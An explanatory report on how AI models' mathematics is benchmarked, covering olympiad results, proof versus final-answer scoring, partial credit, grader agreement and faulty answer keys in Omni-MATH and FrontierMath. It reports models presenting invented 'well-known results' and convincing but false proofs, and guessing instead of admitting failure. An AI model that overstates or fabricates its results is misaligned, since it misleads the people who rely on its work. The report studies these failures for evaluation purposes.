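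*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, RedNote says that it submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and that the rules banned human help during the test. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

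The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects to such results on the grounds that consulting a few individual coordinators is different from official grading, and that the exam changes so much from year to year that AI results are almost impossible to compare precisely. Human contestants' scores give a rough check on the second objection. Five of the 630 contestants that Gizmodo counts had perfect scores in 2025, and seven of 666 did in 2026. By that measure the two exams were about equally hard, so an easier exam is unlikely to explain the rise from 35 points to 42.

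AI models have improved similarly on other contests that require proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the testing platform MathArena, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The best score a year earlier was 30%. A DeepSeek model in a specialized harness scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The official jury marked its solutions, and the score would have placed it among the top three human entrants.

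A model that writes correct proofs of true statements may still fail to detect when it has no proof. MathArena also tests for this by altering results from recent papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove it. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time, although it had scored 95.2% on the USAMO. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, and most other models less than 20%. Dekoninck and colleagues had found the same weakness a year earlier, with models reporting failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. A mathematician who does not already know whether a statement is true would have to check every proof a model gives for it.

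### How well answer scores predict proof scores

Final-answer tests remain common because marking them is quick and repeatable, whereas grading the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus took 13 experts a month. Tests that are easy to mark can also include more problems, which makes their scores more precise. If a model solves 70% of problems of a given kind, the standard error of its score is about 2 percentage points on a 400-problem test but 19 points on a six-problem olympiad. Partial credit reduces the olympiad figure somewhat.

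Test designers can also make answers harder to guess. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) rewrote existing problems partly for this purpose when they built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. In one problem, a collection of 2*n* sets, each of size *m*, must satisfy two conditions: every element belongs to exactly two of the sets, and no two sets share more than one element. The original task was to find the largest possible *m* in terms of *n*, which is 2*n* − 1. The new version fixes *n* at 25, so the answer is 49, which is hard to reach by trial and error. The protection is partial because a model can try *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 and extend the pattern.

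Even if some correct answers rest on bad reasoning, a final-answer test could still be a good substitute for a proof-based one if the same models do well on both. Luong and colleagues' data allow this comparison, because they also built IMO-ProofBench, whose 60 problems require full proofs. Human experts marked each proof out of 7. The table lists the eight models with the highest final-answer scores and their scores on the harder half of the proof problems.

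| Model | Correct final answers | Points for proofs, harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |

Thirteen models took both tests. The rank correlation between their two scores, which would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both tests, is 0.83. It is 0.88 when only the easier half of the proof problems is counted. Answer scores therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly well.

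Answer scores are much less useful for comparing models of similar strength. Among the seven models with answer scores between 60% and 74%, the rank correlation between answer scores and scores on the harder proofs is only 0.32. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were 0.3 percentage points apart on answers, but o3 earned more than five times as many points for proofs. The gap between a model's answer and proof scores is harder to interpret because the two tests contain different problems. Google DeepMind also used both tests while developing its top-ranked model, which may have raised that model's scores.

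MathArena's results from 2026 are similar. Across seven models, the rank correlation between final-answer scores and USAMO scores is 0.86, and GPT-5.5 came first on both. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on final answers, 85.8% to 82.3%, and lost to it on the USAMO, 74.4% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final answers but only 47.0% on the USAMO's proofs. The USAMO's six problems are too few to rank models reliably, as *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance alone.

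A developer can therefore use a final-answer test to see whether a new model is much better than an old one. But anyone choosing between two close competitors for work that involves proofs needs to read some of their proofs. The same applies to a new model from an unfamiliar developer, because its answer score doesn't show whether its reasoning is more like Gemini 2.5 Pro's or o3's in the Open Proof Corpus.

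### Statements with no answer to check

Much of mathematics consists of general statements that have no final answer to check against a key. Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO is to prove that, for any positive whole numbers *k* and *d*, there is a number *N* such that whenever *n* is odd and larger than *N*, every digit of *nᵏ* in base 2*n* is greater than *d*. The problem states the conclusion, so the solver only has to supply the proof.

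Most theorems stating that an object exists, that no such object exists, or that two definitions are equivalent have no exact final answer to check. Only about 3% of the theorems collected for RealMath had a suitable one. A final-answer test drawn from research papers therefore covers a small and unusual part of mathematical research.

Designers can sometimes turn a proof problem into one with a final answer, but the new problem may test something else. Luong and colleagues note that most olympiad geometry problems require proofs. In one problem they adapted, the original task was to prove that a certain angle is 45°. The new task is to find the angle in degrees and divide it by three, which gives 15. A program can get this answer by placing the points at suitable coordinates and measuring the angle, without using the geometry that the original problem was meant to test.

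For many famous conjectures, the final answer can only be "true" or "false". On a final-answer test, a mathematician who believed the Riemann hypothesis would get the same mark as one who could prove it.

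## What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out

Binary scoring (full credit or none) is a separate choice from final-answer testing. A benchmark that asks for proofs can mark each one only as a pass or a fail, as the Open Proof Corpus did, and a final answer can earn partial credit. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) used a five-point scale. In its example, a model asked for the prime divisors of 222, which are 2, 3 and 37, gets 4 points for answering "3 and 37".

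In December 2024, Frieder and colleagues knew of only four mathematics benchmarks in ordinary language that went beyond right-or-wrong scoring. Several proof-based tests, including IMO-ProofBench, have since adopted point scales, but FrontierMath and the benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems still score answers as right or wrong.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems take a test of ten proofs and each passes four. Both fail to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*.

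System A writes that *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 2). It then says the factors are three consecutive numbers, so one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, which makes the product divisible by 6. The last factor should be *n* + 1, and the proof is complete once that digit is corrected.

System B cites a "well-known theorem" that *nᵏ* − *n* is always divisible by *k*(*k* − 1), and sets *k* = 3. No such theorem exists, because for *n* = 2 and *k* = 4 it would require 14 to be divisible by 12. The claim is true for *k* = 3, but that is what the system had to prove, so its answer contributes nothing to a proof.

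A strict grader fails both proofs. If each system's other failures are like these, both systems score 40%, even though a mathematician could use most of System A's work but would have to check every citation in System B's. The two systems' developers also need to fix different problems.

*NaturalProver* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early study of AI-written proofs, tested several systems built on the language model GPT-3. One looked up relevant theorems and definitions automatically, and another was given those used in a human proof. Mathematics students judged 33.6% of individual steps correct for the first system but only 26.3% for the second, even though each wrote correct proofs 24% of the time. The second system more often misapplied a theorem or definition.

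### Error codes, marked steps and points

The most detailed alternative to pass-or-fail scoring is to list what went wrong. GHOSTS, a benchmark by Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, has 709 questions and 15 labels for answers. Ten are error codes, for faults such as a missing case, a wrong computation or a circular argument. The other five are warning codes, for answers that may be correct but, for instance, ramble or change the notation. The grader also rates each answer from 1 to 5. Any rating from 2 to 4 requires at least one error code, while a perfect answer can have warning codes but no error codes.

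One task in GHOSTS is to prove that if *A* and *B* are compact sets, so is *A* + *B*, the set of all sums of a point in *A* and a point in *B*. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. In January 2023 ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and offered a counterexample. It took *A* to be a horizontal line segment and *B* a vertical one, correctly found that their sums fill a square, and then wrongly claimed that the square is not compact.

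A square that includes its edges is closed and bounded, so it is compact. The grader gave the answer a 2, meaning that the model understood the question but got it entirely wrong, and added three codes for seriously wrong or vague statements, a missing proof step and an unsupported inference. None of these codes is for a wrong computation, so they show that the model's problem lay in its reasoning about compactness.

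Error codes can also show changes that an average rating does not show. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues reworded some olympiad questions, for example by telling ChatGPT to proceed step by step. The average rating rose only slightly, but the codes showed fewer wrong statements and computations and more logical errors.

NaturalProofs-Gen, the benchmark behind NaturalProver, has 11 error types, which graders apply to each step of a proof. Writing an even number as 2*k* + 1 is an "invalid deployment" of the definition, and citing the theorem under proof is a "self loop". Welleck and colleagues' best system wrote correct proofs 32% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-3 trained on the same proofs without the added references. The share of steps that repeated something already known fell from 23.1% to 1.9%. But the share with an equation that did not follow from the previous one fell only from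 24.6% to 21.9%, so the system had hardly improved at algebra.

Graders who mark a solution step by step must decide how to treat the steps after the first mistake, which may be sound in themselves but depend on it. Welleck and colleagues let graders answer "cannot determine" for such steps. In December 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in written solutions. It avoids the problem by having models identify only the earliest wrong step, if there is one.

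Point scales give less detail but make it easier to compare systems. Olympiad markers give each solution 0 to 7 points under a scheme written for that problem. A complete solution with a small slip usually earns 6, and a useful first step earns 1 or 2. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, combines a shorter scale with labels. The mathematician who wrote each problem rates the solution from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution, then answers eight yes-or-no questions, four about types of error and four about achievements, such as whether the solution contains an original idea.

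One of their problems is to find a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind for each whole number *g* from 2 upwards. GPT-5 found the full formula and scored 3. Grok 4 scored 2 because its formula still contained a long sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three numbers (2, 9 and 21) and claimed that they implied a quadratic formula. But a quadratic or simpler formula fits any three such values, and this one predicts 38 for *g* = 5, where the correct number is 34. The grader judged that Gemini had made only minor progress. Binary scoring would have given both Grok 4 and Gemini zero.

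The table shows how a grader might mark the two proofs about *n*³ − *n* under each scheme.

| Scheme | System A (wrong digit) | System B (invented theorem) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail |
| GHOSTS | Wrong computation, 4 out of 5 | Unsupported inference, 2 out of 5 |
| NaturalProofs-Gen | Invalid equation in the first step | Invented reference in the first step |
| IMProofBench | Calculation error, 2 out of 3 | Invented result, 0 out of 3 |
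| Olympiad points | 6 out of 7 | 0 out of 7 |

Frieder and colleagues also suggested that graders assign only error and warning codes, and that the rating be calculated from these afterwards. An answer with no error codes would get a perfect rating. People with different needs could then calculate their own ratings from the same codes. A teacher might deduct one point for a wrong computation and three for a missing case, while a researcher who wants to rely on the theorem might give no credit to an answer with either error.

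### The errors that graders find most often

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues each found that faulty logic was the main problem in models' answers. Schmitt and colleagues found the same for newer models on research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, with logical errors in 40% of its answers. Invented results, miscalculations and conceptual errors each occurred in well under 20%.

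These errors can be hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues report that a model typically makes the problem much easier with a single false claim or simplifying assumption, which it often presents as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a user who compared their answers might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

The results also show how much progress a pass rate can miss. GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems, made some progress on 42%, and made no progress on 9%. Right-or-wrong scoring would have counted the 42% as failures. The graders thought about 60% of its attempts contained ideas that could help an expert.

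Formal proofs have a similar problem. A proof assistant's error messages, which Frieder and colleagues compare to compiler errors, give little insight into the mathematical mistake. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) therefore sorts the failures of OpenAI's o3-mini into categories that separate invented lemmas and wrong approaches from unfinished proofs and minor errors. Lean rejects a proof for any of these faults, but a minor error may take seconds to fix.

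### Why binary scoring rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing and so helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero.

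Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including the hardest problems in MATH and a set of olympiad problems called Omni-MATH. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is more than zero when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*. A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than, say, 75% confident can call that threshold *t* and set

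*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The condition then becomes *p*/(1 − *p*) > *t*/(1 − *t*), which is true exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, which does not match their formula.)

Right-or-wrong scoring can rank a model that guesses above an equally capable one that answers "I don't know". Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 problems. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64.

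| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (binary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, because it determines how cautious a model should be. Some human exams already discourage guessing, including the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT. First Proof's experts can also give negative marks.

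The argument proves that guessing raises a binary score, but not that benchmarks made models guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they report that models rewarded only for correct answers often become worse at judging their own confidence and give more wrong answers on other kinds of questions. They instead had the model state its confidence *q* and added a penalty called the Brier score, which is (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and *q*² for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. The average penalty is smallest when *q* equals the true probability of being right, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. This method improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

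Penalties for wrong answers are harder to apply to proofs. If a system can prove a theorem only for even numbers, that partial result is useful, but neither a full answer nor "I don't know" conveys it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories. Even so, the mathematicians in Schmitt and colleagues' study strongly preferred that a model admit failure rather than give a convincing but wrong proof, and the models almost never admitted failure.

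### Problems without a valid answer

Guessing is most obvious when a question has no valid answer. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 99 flawed problems. Mathematicians submitted them for a new benchmark, but the organisers rejected them because they contradicted themselves, lacked a necessary assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it points out that the problem is faulty. It fails if it answers as though the problem were sound or declines without addressing the mathematics.

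Soohak also has 340 well-posed problems at graduate and research level. A program uses a judge model to compare each final answer with the answer key. The table gives average scores over three attempts.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flawed problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
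| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was best at identifying flawed problems but solved less than a third as many sound ones as Gemini 3 Pro. It recognized 73.7% of the flawed problems at least once in three attempts, but did not do so consistently.

More computation helped GPT-OSS-120B solve problems but not recognize flawed ones. When Son and colleagues gave the model a higher reasoning setting and a longer token limit, the share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flawed problems it identified at least once fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

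Scores on the flawed problems could mislead on their own, because a model that objected to every question might do very well. Son and colleagues partly address this by averaging these scores with those on the sound problems and on an easier companion set. GPT-5 ranks above Gemini 3 Pro on this average, although Gemini 3 Pro is slightly better on the two sets of sound problems. Counting how often each model wrongly calls a sound problem flawed would be a more direct check.

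The models in this study are also about a year old. Newer models would probably do better, as GPT-5.5 did on MathArena's similar test with false statements.

### Objections to partial credit

Mathematicians have good reason to mark proofs as pass or fail, because a proof with a gap does not establish its theorem. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap in one part of the long argument. However much of the rest was correct, the theorem remained unproved until Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around the gap in 1994, and anyone who relied on it before then was taking a risk.

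Most of Wiles's argument survived, however, and partial credit would have recorded its value. Whether to give partial credit depends on the purpose of the test. Only a complete proof can support a claim that an AI system has solved an open problem, but binary scoring can be useless for comparing systems that fail. On the Erdős problems, for example, most models scored zero, which doesn't show whether any of them came close.

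Partial credit can also reward text that only looks like progress. A model may add a false assumption and then write several pages of correct mathematics about an easier problem, and a carelessly written rubric would give it points for those pages. Partial credit can encourage guessing as well. If a failed attempt typically earns 2 points out of 7 and an admission of failure earns none, a model scores best by always attempting a proof. WildBench, the only benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' list that did not use binary scoring, has this weakness, since its ten-point scale may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

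A rubric can limit both problems by giving points only for specific results that lead towards the solution and deducting points for false claims presented as proved. Under such a rubric, System B would score lower for its invented theorem than for submitting nothing.

### How far human graders agree

Detailed marking is less useful if the marks depend on who gives them. Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades in a pair were the same on the scale from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of cases and within one point in 89.6%. The table shows how often the graders agreed on the yes-or-no questions.

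| Whether the model... | Agreement |
|---|---|
| reached the right result | 93.7% |
| understood the problem | 81.5% |
| made useful progress | 75.9% |
| invented facts | 74.4% |
| misunderstood a concept | 74.0% |
| miscalculated | 70.4% |
| had an original idea | 68.9% |
| used faulty logic | 66.7% |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two graders each reported faulty logic in a random 40% of answers, they would agree 52% of the time, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The real graders did only moderately better, agreeing 66.7% of the time on faulty logic, which was the most common error and the one they agreed on least. If two graders each reported invented facts in a random 15% of answers, they would agree 74.5% of the time, about as often as the real graders did. The true rates in this sample may differ, but the calculation is a reason for caution about small differences between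 models in how often they make a given type of error.

These results support binary scoring, since graders mostly agreed on whether the end result was correct and disagreed more about what had gone wrong. Welleck and colleagues, however, found that graders agreed more on broad types of error than on how correct or useful a whole proof was. Overall agreement was only fair, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their graders were students who rated whole proofs from 0 to 5, which may be harder to do consistently than checking a step for a particular fault.

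Frieder and colleagues reply that disagreement is worth recording. They point to computer vision, where researchers have developed methods for using the full range of human responses to an image. A mathematics benchmark could similarly publish every grader's marks. If two of three graders report a missing step, readers can then see that the graders disagreed, whereas a majority vote would record only that the step is missing.

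When Schmitt and colleagues examined disagreements between graders, they found that the second grader had sometimes marked a solution wrong because that grader did not know that a theorem the model cited exists and applies. Averaging the two marks would have given a correct proof a mediocre score. With separate marks, the organisers can see which answers need a specialist.

The time that grading takes is a more serious obstacle. The 1,636 ratings for GHOSTS took several hundred hours of work by people with at least a master's degree in mathematics, and a second grader checked only a small sample from each part of the benchmark.

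## Faulty problems, answer keys and answer matching

Some answers marked wrong are correct, because of faults in the test. The problem may be defective, the answer key may be wrong, or the grader may fail to recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Each of these faults lowers a model's score just as a real mistake would.

### Three faults that look like a model's mistake

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied the grading of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems from contest websites. They found all three faults in the marks of a single model, GPT-5.

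One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" if *x* = 3, but the benchmark does not include the figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure. The answer key lists 23, so the grader marked the reply wrong.

Another problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. The solution stored with the problem finds the smallest pairs and presents them as the complete list. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all the pairs with *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1), of which there are infinitely many. A grader that relied on the key marked this answer wrong.

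In the third case, water in a cone-shaped flask is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down, and the task is to find the height of the cone. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. The key has 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number, but one grader marked the answer wrong.

The faults also need different repairs. After correcting an answer key or a grader, testers can regrade the old answers, but after correcting a problem statement they have to rerun the models. Epoch AI did both in January 2026 for two problems in the top tier of FrontierMath. Fixing the grader for one problem gave GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 credit for it. The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two solved the corrected version. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points.

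### How programs match final answers

The simplest graders extract the model's final answer, remove spaces and other trivial differences, and check whether the remaining text exactly matches the key. Extraction is easier when the answer is in a marked box, as in MATH.

More flexible graders test for symbolic equivalence by subtracting one answer from the other and using a computer algebra program to check whether the difference simplifies to zero. This works for the two expressions for the height of the cone.

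Some equivalent expressions are much harder to match. The answer key for another Omni-MATH problem gives a sum in which *i* runs from 1 to *n* and each term is the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1. GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. Both expressions equal 7 when *n* = 4, but two mathematicians, helped by several language models, had to prove that they agree for every *n*.

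A program can instead compare the values of two expressions at a few test points, but it may then accept wrong answers. If all the test points are positive, for example, it cannot distinguish *x* from |*x*|. Rounding can also hide a small difference, as with *e* raised to the power π√163, which is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one.

FrontierMath avoids most differences of notation by having the model submit a Python function that returns the answer. For the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, a model could submit this:

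```python
def answer():
    return sum(2 * i + 1 for i in range(100))
```

Epoch AI gives the function 30 seconds to run. The same loop, adding up the first trillion odd numbers, would be mathematically correct but would run out of time, while a function that returned 10²⁴ would pass. Lucky guesses are very unlikely because most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions.

The other option is to have a model judge whether the answer agrees with the key. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists an "equality checker" of this kind in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table gives examples of how each method can go wrong.

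| Method | Correct answer that may fail | Wrong answer that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 0.5 when the key has 1/2 | 30 minutes when the key's "30" means seconds |
| Boxed answer | The right number outside the box | Two candidate answers in boxes, if the program accepts either |
| Symbolic equivalence | A formula that the program cannot simplify | *x* in place of \|*x*\|, if the program assumes *x* is positive |
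| Submitted function | A correct calculation that takes too long | A close decimal approximation, if the program allows for rounding |
| Model judge | An equivalent fraction that the judge does not recognize | An answer that only resembles the key |

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a program failed to extract the final answer from responses to a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The program found no final choice in 1.5% of 345,600 responses and marked them wrong. The rate reached 4.2% for one model, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The researchers had also tried a model judge, but human checks showed that it gave credit too freely, so they kept the program.

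### How two judges marked Omni-MATH

Ballon and colleagues repaired Omni-MATH before they tested its graders. A mathematician read every problem twice. To produce the repaired version, Omni-MATH-2, they edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 ask for a proof, 61 come with an image, 54 ask for an estimate, and 25 are unusable for reasons such as being blank or duplicated. A few have more than one tag.

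One of the estimation problems asks how many whole numbers up to a million are "almost-square", meaning the product of two whole numbers of similar size. The exact answer is 130,348, and the contest awarded points for close estimates. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned about 18 of the 25 points, but the grader gave it no credit.

Ballon and colleagues then ran five models on the 4,181 untagged problems and had two model judges mark the answers. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team had trained for this purpose.

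| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded its answers and first when GPT-5 mini graded the same answers. Its two scores differed by 3.3 percentage points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12.0 points on the hardest quarter.

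The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians checked 100 of these cases and found errors in the benchmark itself in 14, including 11 wrong or incomplete answer keys. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it had misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

GPT-5's overall scores from the two judges differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 problems. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, so GPT-5 mini must have passed about 191 that Omni-Judge failed, and failed about 147 that Omni-Judge passed. Omni-Judge therefore made many mistakes in both directions, which mostly cancelled out for GPT-5 but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

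The mathematicians looked only at disagreements and would have missed any error that both judges made, so these results do not show that GPT-5 mini is always right. The judges shared at least one weakness. For 28 of the problems with images, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the necessary information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

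### The FrontierMath audit

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a faulty grading script. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but allowed for 10% to be cautious.

Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

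The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed another 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

Every model's score rose, and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter does not give any model's scores on both versions, so readers can only estimate how much the corrections changed a particular model's score.

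A mistake in the statement of one public sample problem went unnoticed at first because correct answers to the problem as written looked like failures. Several models had correctly answered 281,718,171,540, which did not match the key. Epoch AI corrected the statement in January 2026.

### The highest score that a perfect solver can get

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong, and a model's true success rate is *p*. If the model is equally likely to solve problems with right and wrong keys, and never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its expected score is

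*p*(1 − *e*)

A perfect solver (*p* = 1) scores 1 − *e*. If a third of the keys are wrong, that score is about 67%, and a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%.

| True success rate | Score if 5% of keys are wrong | Score if a third are wrong | Score if 42% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 60.0% | 52.2% |
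| 100% | 95.0% | 66.7% | 58.0% |

The table also suggests why FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed for so long. If 42% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver loses 42 percentage points, but a model that can solve only 10% of the problems loses about 4, which is easy to overlook.

Neither assumption is entirely realistic. Wrong keys may be more common among hard problems, where authors make more mistakes. In the example with a true success rate of 90%, the score would be 67% if all the problems the model can't solve had wrong keys, and 57% if none did. A model may also make the same mistake as the author. If it matches a wrong key with probability *m*, its expected score rises by *em*. Some ambiguous problems don't lower the score, because most solvers read them as the author intended.

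GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83% on the corrected version. If all 19 faulty problems were private and GPT-5.4 Pro failed every one, the corrections could explain anywhere from about 6 to 36 of the roughly 45 points between these scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% corresponds to 18 of the 48 private problems, so under those assumptions it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. The corrected version has 41 private problems, including 12 that were repaired. GPT-5.4 Pro would score 44% on that version if it solved none of the repaired problems and 73% if it solved them all.

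A wrong answer key can also make a problem look impossibly hard. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on FrontierMath's first three tiers and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. It also had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, without success. Epoch AI concluded that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the problems however often they tried, and that about 20% were probably beyond them even if another 10% were faulty.

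The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, which left 57% sound. If models had earned credit on few of the faulty problems, they had already solved nearly every sound one by October 2025. The two percentages probably match partly by coincidence, since some of the faults would not have stopped a model from getting credit. Still, errors in the answer key may account for much of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

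### When faults change the ranking

Wrong keys that no model matches tend to narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. If a third of the keys were wrong, models with true success rates of 90% and 84% would score 60% and 56%.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested this on medical questions. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the keys and judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, which matter more for the ranking. But removing all 125 doubtful questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged.

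The Stanford researcher Koyejo is more pessimistic, warning with colleagues in a Stanford article (2025) that flawed questions can cause weaker models to rank above stronger ones and mislead developers about where to spend money. This danger is real when a fault affects some models more than others. Omni-Judge, for example, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points but did not lower Kimi K2 Thinking's, perhaps because the two models write their answers differently. Matching errors therefore threaten rankings more than wrong answer keys that all models fail alike, and a developer comparing two models should check a sample of the answers marked wrong for each.

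### Audits of other answer keys

High error rates also occur outside mathematics. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. A review titled *About 30 of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry biology answers* estimated that about 30% of the answers in those two subjects were doubtful. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, then checked biology, chemistry and health questions itself and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Expert disagreement in those fields does not always mean that the key is wrong, whereas in mathematics a proof can usually settle whether an answer is correct.

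Small audits for wrong answer keys can be simple. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one of the models had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods as simple random, stratified and convenience, but the correct order was stratified, simple random and convenience.

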